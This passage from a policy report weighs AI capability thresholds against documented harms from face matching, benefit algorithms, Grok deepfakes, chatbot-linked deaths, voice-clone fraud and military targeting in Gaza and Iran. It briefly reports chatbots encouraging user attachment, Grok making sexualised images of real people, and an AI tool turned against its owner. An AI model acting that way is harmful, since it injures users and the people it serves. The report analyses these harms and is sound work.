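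It also falls outside what most capability tests measure. A developer's cyber evaluation tests whether a model can find security flaws or carry out an attack. The thieves needed a tool they could turn against its owner, and the tool's permissions may have mattered more than its intelligence. A fairly weak model with access to sensitive systems could be more useful to a thief than a much more capable one without that access.

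Critics can reasonably cite the theft as evidence that the setting in which a company uses AI deserves as much scrutiny as the model's abilities. Defenders can cite it as confirmation that an incident involving AI can cost billions, so critics can hardly use it to argue that the losses the thresholds describe are impossibly large. But a threshold based on what a model can do might not have prevented the theft.

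### How the predictions have fared

The strongest sceptical prediction was that language models could not do the dangerous things at all. That prediction has plainly failed in cybersecurity. In biology, Transformer describes an early argument that a chatbot could offer bad actors nothing beyond what a search engine already gave them. That argument held up in RAND's 2024 study and, on the main measure, in Active Site's laboratory study. It failed badly in the computer-based trial, where both groups of novices had search engines and the group that also had models did four times better.

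The more limited sceptical prediction, that better chatbots would not soon lead to a biological disaster, has been correct so far. The experts who forecast Active Site's results overestimated the danger from mid-2025 models. METR (2026) contrasts the uncertainty about how much models help in practice with a test result from early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. High scores on written tests did not reliably predict what beginners could do in a laboratory.

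Defenders of the thresholds predicted that dangerous cyber abilities would appear first and that harm might follow. That is broadly what happened, at least up to the level of espionage and break-ins. They were less accurate about where the trouble would start. Much of their threat modeling dealt with malicious outsiders, but several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 began in the developers' own tests.

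Some of the defenders' predictions cannot yet be checked. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei wrote that if malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He gave no date, so another year without such an attack would not count against his prediction. Casper's forecast that open-weight models might catch up in hacking by around Christmas is easier to check, but in early December that date was still three weeks away.

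## Which AI systems cause the harm recorded so far?

Many critics of the thresholds hold that present harm comes mainly from specialised tools such as face-matching programs, so rules for general-purpose models do little about it. Most of the cases that made news before 2023 fit this view. Since then, chatbots and programs that generate images, video and voices have accounted for much of the newer harm. Some of the companies behind these products also write frontier safety frameworks.

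### What the incident counts measure

No government keeps a full record of harm from AI, so researchers mostly rely on collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and human editors check that AI was involved in each case. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Responsible AI* (2026) from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022.

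The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor that uses language models to sort each day's news. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, or about 3,900 a year. That is nearly eleven times the other database's total for 2025, largely because the two projects collect reports differently.

The OECD monitor also includes hazards, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. In early December 2026, the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards. They included a stress test by the rating agency Fitch, which had not downgraded anyone, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The total is therefore not a count of harms, because it includes some events that harmed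 no one.

Neither the OECD's project nor the AI Incident Database can measure how often AI does harm. Journalists cover only some cases, and the OECD does not verify their reports. Its software may also count an article published more than four days after an event as a new event. The entries in the AI Incident Database depend on what its editors choose to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. About 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the database's editors, noticed reports of fake election videos and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a sign of how common a harm is.

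The totals are even less useful for judging severity, because they count a mass error and a single fraud as one entry each. Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and that incident counts the same as a man in the Indian city of Indore losing about $2,000 to a cloned voice.

Some of the increase since 2022 is probably real, since far more people now use AI, but some of it reflects closer attention from the press. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024, though those that had incidents tended to have more of them. These collections of incidents are better at showing which subjects the press covers than at measuring the increase in incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards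 reported by the media* (2026) uses them to track how the share of coverage changed for 14 themes.

### How AI systems come to do harm

Individual cases can still show how harm happens. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She derived six mechanisms from them, then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 entries:

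- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nudes.
- **Misuse:** someone turns an ordinary system to a harmful end, as when state-backed hackers used ChatGPT for phishing.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker exploits a weakness in the system itself, for example to get round a chatbot's safeguards.
- **AI failures:** the system makes an error or gives biased results.
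- **Failures of human oversight:** the person who should catch an error accepts it.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage where it is used. A scheduling program at Starbucks cut the company's costs but left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because reports did not identify the system.

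She concludes that no single approach to prevention will work. Better testing reduces AI failures but doesn't stop a reviewer from trusting the machine too much, and security measures don't fix a bad shift schedule. She recommends impact assessments before deployment, a way for people to challenge decisions, and mandatory incident reporting.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. This is the best support in the incident data for the critics' view of specialised tools, but the evidence for it is limited. Her many examples of harm from single-purpose systems show that a system does not have to be powerful to do damage. However, she did not calculate a correlation or report how many of the 200 incidents involved each kind of system. She also observes that general-purpose models appear more often than specialised ones in cases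 of malicious misuse.

### Wrongful arrests after face matching

Face-matching software fits the critics' description best, because it does one thing and the people it harms are easy to identify once a case becomes public. The highest recent count of wrongful arrests linked to it in the United States is at least 16, which Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* attributed in September 2026 to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* counted 15 that June, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March.

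All of these figures are minimums, because a defendant can blame the software only after learning that the police used it. The AI Incident Database records that police in Miami ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of defendants were told that the software had been used. If that share holds for all 186 arrests, more than 170 people were not told about a match they could have challenged. The Miami figures don't show how many of them were innocent, though most may well have been guilty.

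The police often dispute that the software caused an arrest. In 2025 the software flagged Jalil Richardson of North Carolina as an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car in Florida. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although time cards showed that he had been at work. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office as saying it was wrong to assume that the match was the deciding factor. But the only other investigative method Reason could identify was a photo lineup.

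A photo lineup does little to confirm a facial recognition match. The software searches for people who look like the culprit, so even a false match will usually resemble him. The police then place the matched person's photo among others chosen to resemble that person rather than the culprit, and the witness tends to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, attribute at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests they list to lineups tainted in this way.

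The case of Angela Lipps shows how much the harm also depends on the police. She lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles from Fargo, North Dakota, where someone had used false identity cards to steal from banks. According to her lawsuit, Fargo police obtained a warrant based on a match from the company Clearview AI, while police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. She spent more than five months in jail. If her account is right, she would not have been arrested without the match, but a more careful detective would not have sought a warrant based on it alone. The city has acknowledged errors in the investigation.

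No capability threshold covers face matching. Other safeguards existed but often failed. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* notes that West Fargo and state policies forbade officers to rely on a match alone. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using face matching. A settlement in Detroit and a law in Indiana also bar officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a lineup.

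American constitutional law may offer more protection in future. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud two years earlier. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective, for now, the immunity that often protects American police.

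### Wrong decisions about benefits and fraud

Software that allocates benefits or flags fraud can harm far more people at once, though these cases attract less attention. No reliable worldwide total exists. One of the clearest examples comes from an Arkansas programme that paid for home care for people with disabilities. The state introduced an algorithm that set each person's hours of care from answers to a questionnaire, and many people lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated hours for more than 19% of people on the programme.

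Causation is better established in this case than in most AI cases, because a court examined the algorithm and the errors were in its calculations. Despite repeated complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look, and the law eventually helped people who could get a lawyer.

A British case shows how harm can result from both software and the people who review its output. Immigrants had to pass an English test, and the company that ran it used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take it. Over three years the program flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The reviewers should have doubted a program whose results implied that nearly everyone was cheating. The government cancelled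 thousands of visas based on the invalidated tests. Some of the accused may have cheated, so the number of wrongful decisions is uncertain.

Both systems were specialised tools and weak by the standards of a frontier model. Some of the worst scandals of this kind involved even simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent unlawful demands for repayment to hundreds of thousands of people, relied largely on averaging their incomes, so a strict definition of AI would exclude it. A threshold based on a model's capabilities cannot prevent harm from a system whose main fault is bad arithmetic. Impact assessments and a right to human review would help more. The European Union's AI Act requires such assessments for some high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that requirement along with others.

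### Sexual images made without consent

Sexual deepfakes come from both specialised and general-purpose AI systems. Many are made with "nudify" apps built for the purpose, but the largest known episode involved Grok, the general-purpose chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, an update let users of the social network X turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, though this figure is not limited to illegal images.

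Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In December 2026 New Mexico's Department of Justice sued xAI, X and Musk, alleging that they had ignored repeated warnings and that some of Grok's images showed children from the state.

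There is little doubt about the cause of this harm, because users asked for the images, the model made them, and making or sharing such an image itself injures the person it depicts. xAI's response suggests that a developer can restrict this use of its model.

The usual capability thresholds would still have had no effect. The main frameworks set no thresholds for sexual images, and the humiliation of a teenager does not meet a threshold defined by mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Hoffmann dates image generators of this sort to about 2017 and links the later surge in cases to how easy the generators were to get. Image generators would therefore have crossed a threshold triggered by a new ability years before the Grok episode, but a review of the December update might have caught the problem.

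Criminal law applies mostly to the people who publish the images. Atherton lists two cases under the American Take It Down Act, including one against a man accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. New Mexico's case against xAI may show whether existing law also applies to a company whose general-purpose model made the images. The European ban on nudification apps, which began to apply the day after the suit was reported, addresses the tools more directly.

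### Deaths linked to chatbots

Most of the deaths that people have linked to chatbots involve general-purpose models, and causation is hardest to establish in these cases. No reliable total of such deaths exists. At least five entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 involve a death. Four mention ChatGPT, and the fifth concerns an AI-generated video that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide in Texas.

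The part that ChatGPT allegedly played differs a good deal between the four:

- A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations in which, according to the allegation, OpenAI should have intervened.
- A homicide in Maine followed a delusional state in which ChatGPT use was reportedly a factor.
- In a mass shooting at Florida State University, ChatGPT allegedly helped with the planning.
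- In the killing of two doctoral students in Florida, someone reportedly asked it about concealing bodies before and after the crime.

The last case is evidence that the chatbot was misused, but not that it caused the deaths. Even in the others, distress may be what led the person to talk to the chatbot, so a troubling conversation before a death does not show that the chatbot contributed to it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a given year without it. Even if the chatbot had no effect, 10,000 users would die by suicide that year. If it raised the rate by 1%, it would cause another 100 deaths, which nobody could identify from news reports.

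Those 100 deaths would not meet California's severity floor, because each would be a separate incident. The developer is well placed to look for such an effect, because it has the conversations and can compare versions of its model.

Stanford HAI describes a test called INTIMA, in which Kaffee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 368 prompts of the kind people write to an AI companion. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they should not, more often than they set limits, for example by directing the person to other people. The test did not measure harm to anyone, but it makes the more serious allegations easier to believe. The balance varied between developers, which suggests that it depends partly on design. Stanford HAI adds that most AI safety frameworks deal with factual errors and offensive output, and leave out harms that develop over a long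 relationship with a chatbot.

Companion chatbots also blur the line between general-purpose models and specialised tools. Replika and Character.ai sell companionship, a narrower purpose than ChatGPT's, but they too depend on language models that can discuss almost anything. Families have mostly turned to the courts, and the family of a 14-year-old who died settled with Google and Character.ai. The newer state laws on chatbots may do more than lawsuits to prevent such deaths.

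### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Scams and impersonation were the largest group in Atherton's list, with 27 of the 148 entries. Besides the $2,000 in Indore, reported losses include $13,000 in Washington State, where a caller imitated a man's daughter, and nearly $1 million in Ontario, where scammers used a fake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, on an older person. One entry links networks that used an AI-powered scam platform to $75 million in proceeds, but does not establish how much of that money AI helped them steal. Individual losses can be large, but adding up these cases would not give even a rough estimate of all such fraud.

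It is usually clear that the victims lost money, but often unclear how much AI contributed. Someone who hears a panicked relative on a bad telephone line rarely has a recording for an expert to examine, and criminals imitated relatives long before voice cloning. Many of the voices and videos therefore appear in the database as "purported" deepfakes. Even when a voice or video is certainly a deepfake, it is uncertain how much AI helped the criminal, because some victims would have believed an ordinary impostor.

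The kind of system is also often unknown. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unidentified developer. Atherton told him that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, reports name Meta but not the tool that made the fake. Some of the tools only copy voices, while others are general-purpose. For example, Google alleged that criminals had used its Gemini model to create websites for text-message scams, a case Atherton lists separately under cybersecurity.

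Fraud was already a crime, so the gap is less in the law than in its enforcement. Platforms and toolmakers can act earlier than the police. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs support Content Credentials, a system that labels AI-generated material, but in January 2026 the image generator Midjourney did not. Labels do little for victims of telephone scams. Platforms may also earn money from scam advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta had projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the figure rough and too inclusive.

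Capability thresholds would catch little of this harm. A cyber safeguard might block requests to build a phishing site, but voice cloning is not a cyber capability under the frameworks' definitions. Each victim's loss is also far below the severity floor.

### Specialised tools and general-purpose models compared

The table sorts the documented cases by the kind of system involved. It leaves out deaths in war and large cyber thefts.

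| Harm | Best available figure | Specialised tools | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after face matching | At least 16 in the United States | All known cases | None known |
| Wrong decisions on benefits or fraud | More than 19% of people on one Arkansas programme; no overall total | Arkansas's care algorithm, Britain's voice check | None among these cases |
| Sexual images without consent | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok at one point; no overall total | Nudify apps | Grok |
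| Deaths linked to chatbots | At least five entries in three months, with causation disputed; no overall total | Companion apps, though built on language models | ChatGPT |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | 27 entries on scams in three months; no overall total | Voice-cloning programs | Chatbots that write scam sites; many tools unknown |

News reports of AI harm have shifted towards generated content and chatbots. Before 2023, according to Booth, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database. Since then, deepfake video incidents have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious AI use have risen eightfold since 2022, though that figure depends on a language model's sorting of the reports, which researchers have not fully validated.

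Atherton's list shows a similar pattern for mid-2026. His groups for scams, political fakes, sexual images, false citations, chatbots, agents and other synthetic media contain 117 of the 148 entries, or 79%. The remaining 31 cover vehicles and robots, decisions by public bodies, and employment or pricing, where specialised tools are more common. This division is crude. For example, one of the entries on decisions by public bodies involves Gemini, and a program that only makes fake videos is generative but not general-purpose.

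News coverage also probably exaggerates the change. A fake video of a prime minister is public, but a disabled person who loses a few hours of care may never learn that an algorithm made the decision. Hoffmann suspects that the press under-reports integration harm for this reason. Older specialised tools could therefore be doing more damage than is reported. Counting entries also ignores severity, since a fake celebrity photograph counts as much as five months in jail.

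The critics are right that present harm is real and that capability thresholds would have caught almost none of it. The systems behind wrongful arrests and wrong decisions about benefits are narrow, but Grok and ChatGPT are not. Technical progress has contributed to the newer harm by making fakes more convincing and cheaper to produce, though these advances are much more ordinary than the ability to design a pathogen.

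Harm from a developer's own general-purpose model weakens one of the critics' arguments but strengthens another. Defenders can answer a complaint about face matching by pointing out that OpenAI does not sell the software to the police. They cannot give that answer when the developer made the model and already has filters and staff to monitor it. California's law covers general-purpose models that are large enough, so in these cases it is the severity floor and the list of risks that exclude the harm, not the law's restriction to general-purpose models.

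The two groups of harm therefore need different remedies. Extending frontier rules to specialised tools might have helped Angela Lipps, though a rule about warrants would have helped her more directly. That extension would not have helped the women whose photographs Grok altered. Adding sexual images to xAI's own release rules might have protected them, but it would not have kept Lipps out of jail.

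## Military targeting systems

Software that helps an army choose its targets can contribute to hundreds of deaths in a day, whereas fraud and wrongful arrests usually harm people one at a time. Critics of capability thresholds regard this software as their gravest example of present harm. Most of it is decision-support software, which selects, ranks or checks targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without that decision. The limits AI companies announce for military use mostly concern autonomous weapons, but the best-documented systems in Gaza and Iran were decision-support systems.

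### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most public information about Israel's systems comes from unnamed intelligence officers. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, described a program of the same name that looked for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army first gave the program data about people it already considered militants. The program then compared almost everyone in Gaza with them and scored each person from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics matched, according to Fortune (2024). The data also included some civil defence workers, so the program could have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of a militant. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

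Gospel picked out buildings rather than people. The Conversation describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to his family. All three were specialised tools rather than general-purpose models.

An officer had to approve each person before a strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one officer who told +972 that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three working days. At five minutes per name, the review would take about 3,080 hours.

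These totals do not show that the army bombed everyone on the list or that every officer worked so fast. The army's rules seem to explain the short reviews better than lack of time does. The same officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes. Early in the war, the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). They mainly confirmed that the target was male.

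The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was only about 90% accurate. If that figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of them.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Fortune could not verify what the officers said. The existence of the program is therefore much better established than the 20-second reviews or the error rate.

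General-purpose models also played a smaller role in Gaza. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list, though someone caught the mistake.

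### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The project behind it began in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 2026 Maven combined radar signals, images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to attack a target and proposed munitions and a line of attack.

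During the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list and rank targets of a given type, such as radar stations or senior officers. After an attack, it could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Post's sources said that Claude processed classified information and that the pairing sped up the campaign. Published accounts do not separate Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software. They show that a general-purpose model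 helped with targeting, but not that it chose any particular target. Khlaaf and colleagues had correctly warned in 2024 that armies would adapt commercial models for this work.

People take part at several stages of targeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of possible targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry up to date. Staff nominate targets from it, legal advisers review them, and usually a three-star commander approves them.

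The speed of the US campaign in Iran is easy to overstate. In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey report that the United States credited AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day, and that its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At 1,000 strikes a day, the total would have been 38,000. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) gives the number for the first 24 hours, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a total up to 11 March.

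| Period | Targets struck by the United States | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | 458 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 342 |

The average for the last 26 days was below 300. The figure of 1,000 a day therefore describes the opening of the war, or perhaps the number of targets the software could propose. An American admiral's statement that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour also describes processing, because those decisions include dismissing a target.

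Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, documented nearly 1,700 in Iran during the first 40 days. *Between Missiles and Repression*, by the Iranian human rights organisation HRANA, counts at least 1,701 civilians killed and another 714 people whose status it could not confirm. Estimates compiled in NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* range from 1,030 to 2,362. Dividing these deaths by the 13,000 American targets would not give the number of deaths per target, because Israel was also bombing Iran. The counts also don't show how many people died in strikes that AI had recommended.

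The American military may not know which of its strikes used AI. Airwars asked it about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been part of the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes for which an official had publicly credited AI. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said that recording whether AI had made a recommendation would be trivial for an engineer.

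### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September. It relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

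The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, but the main American database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing the list from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had left the team out of the planning.

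Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target. According to a person familiar with the work, the feature has already caught some anomalies. Software could evidently do some of the checking that staff had expected, although it might still have missed this error.

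Earlier accounts gave AI a smaller role. In March, officials attributed the mistake to human error and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The September account is compatible with both statements. The false label predated the war by years, but staff who were working very fast and trusted the software too much missed chances to correct it.

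Nothing published establishes that an AI system independently chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes. It is also unknown whether Claude processed the school's record. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* criticises early coverage for focusing on whether Claude selected the school, and blames the military's targeting bureaucracy instead. The inquiry's report might answer some of these questions, but in October Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

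### What companies and laws do not test

Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' "red lines" are a very low standard. A company that refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons can seem responsible while its models help choose targets for people to approve. The tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Buyers also learn little from them about how tired or hurried officers will treat the model's suggestions.

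Shoker and Dorsey argue that laws on catastrophic risk leave the same gap. Illinois's SB 315 requires companies to assess such risks, but the frameworks it builds on have focused on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Shoker and Dorsey trace these laws to voluntary commitments that the companies made under President Biden, and ask whom the safety agenda leaves out when legislators adopt the industry's priorities. Khlaaf similarly told PBS that Anthropic, whose model helps with military decisions, should worry much more about targeting accuracy than about CBRN.

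The Minab strike is a useful test of this argument because it killed about three times as many people as California's severity floor requires, so the size of the harm does not keep it outside the law. A general-purpose model was part of the targeting system, though its contribution to this strike is unknown. But California's law covers a killing only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people approved this strike. A lawyer might argue that a rushed approval is not meaningful oversight. Even then, the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so coverage would depend on whether the strike was lawful.

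### Human decisions and the law of war

The military's main reply is that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

How much human review protects civilians depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors leave 10 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 10% leave 90. Researchers have found that people often accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which they call automation bias. The accounts of Lavender and Minab suggest that reviews can be very poor, but neither includes a measurement of how many errors reviewers caught.

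Khlaaf argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. That follows if the people reviewing a model's recommendations approve nearly all of them, but if they catch most errors, a model unfit to fire a missile could still be useful to the person deciding. People also make grave mistakes, so a fair test would compare the same staff with and without the software. Shoker and Dorsey find the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested.

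Defenders can also say that the law of war already governs these strikes. It requires armies to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike, on the town of Lamerd, that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, although it could support later cases in international courts. The law did not prevent the Minab strike, and nobody outside the Pentagon can force it to explain quickly what went wrong.

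Like California's severity floor, the law of war judges each incident separately. Hehir (2026) observes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful. A thousand such strikes would kill 10,000 people without necessarily breaking the law. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, so at least one organisation worried about catastrophe is still interested in targeting.

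A stronger reply to the critics, at least about Minab, is that old data and commanders' decisions were at fault. Even a perfect ranking program might recommend a school if its records describe the site as a naval base. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Post that supplying current and accurate data is the biggest challenge. Commanders also decided how fast to work and how much checking to cut, though the software made that speed possible. If they had used the time it saved to look at recent satellite images, the software might have helped prevent the strike.

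### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

A developer can restrict military use by contract, and Anthropic tried to. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk when negotiations failed in February 2026, and he issued the formal decision on 3 March. The military still used Claude in Iran while it arranged a replacement.

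A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing authorised work. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but considered them irrelevant.

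Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

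The dispute weakens the idea that contracts can cover the present harms that catastrophic-risk thresholds leave out. Anthropic accepted a serious commercial loss to keep its two limits, which is good evidence that it meant them. But neither limit ruled out ranking targets for human approval, so Claude's work in Maven could have continued even if the Pentagon had agreed to both. Other companies, including OpenAI, have since taken over Anthropic's role.

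### A threshold or a test in use

A developer could turn Anthropic's existing tests of military targeting into a capability threshold, but the harm does not rise reliably with the model's ability. Lavender was far less capable than Claude, and a better model might have noticed the playground in the satellite images of Minab. The usual safeguards, such as refusing requests, make sense when the user is a terrorist, but they would not fit well here because the user is an army that has bought the model for targeting.

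Shoker and Dorsey want independent overseers to test the whole system before an army relies on it, including the data, the screens, the officers, the chain of command and the pace of work. An examiner could put 100 civilian sites, falsely labelled as bases, into an exercise with several thousand targets. Staff would work through the list at different speeds, with and without the software, and the examiner would count how many false targets they rejected. This would provide the catch rate that the argument about human control lacks. It might also show that officers were relying on the software for a warning it did not give.

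Khlaaf gave PBS an example of why laboratory results are not enough. The Air Force believed that one of its targeting models was 90% accurate, but it was only 25% accurate in practice. According to the Pentagon, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that this does not show whether the information was any better.

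A developer could not run such a test alone, because the test would need classified data and serving officers. The Pentagon has both, but its centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. A company could refuse to supply a model until the test was done, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that risky. Congress could instead require the test by law, which would bind the military whichever company's model it used.

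## Specialised biological tools

Some of the people who fear catastrophe also think that capability thresholds cover the wrong systems. They point to the AI software that biologists use to study proteins, genes and viruses. It might one day help someone design a biological weapon, but it is specialised, usually small, and mostly built by universities rather than the companies that write frontier safety frameworks. Smith, Rose and colleagues made this case in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They argued that these tools would probably need different measures from frontier models.

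### What biological tools do

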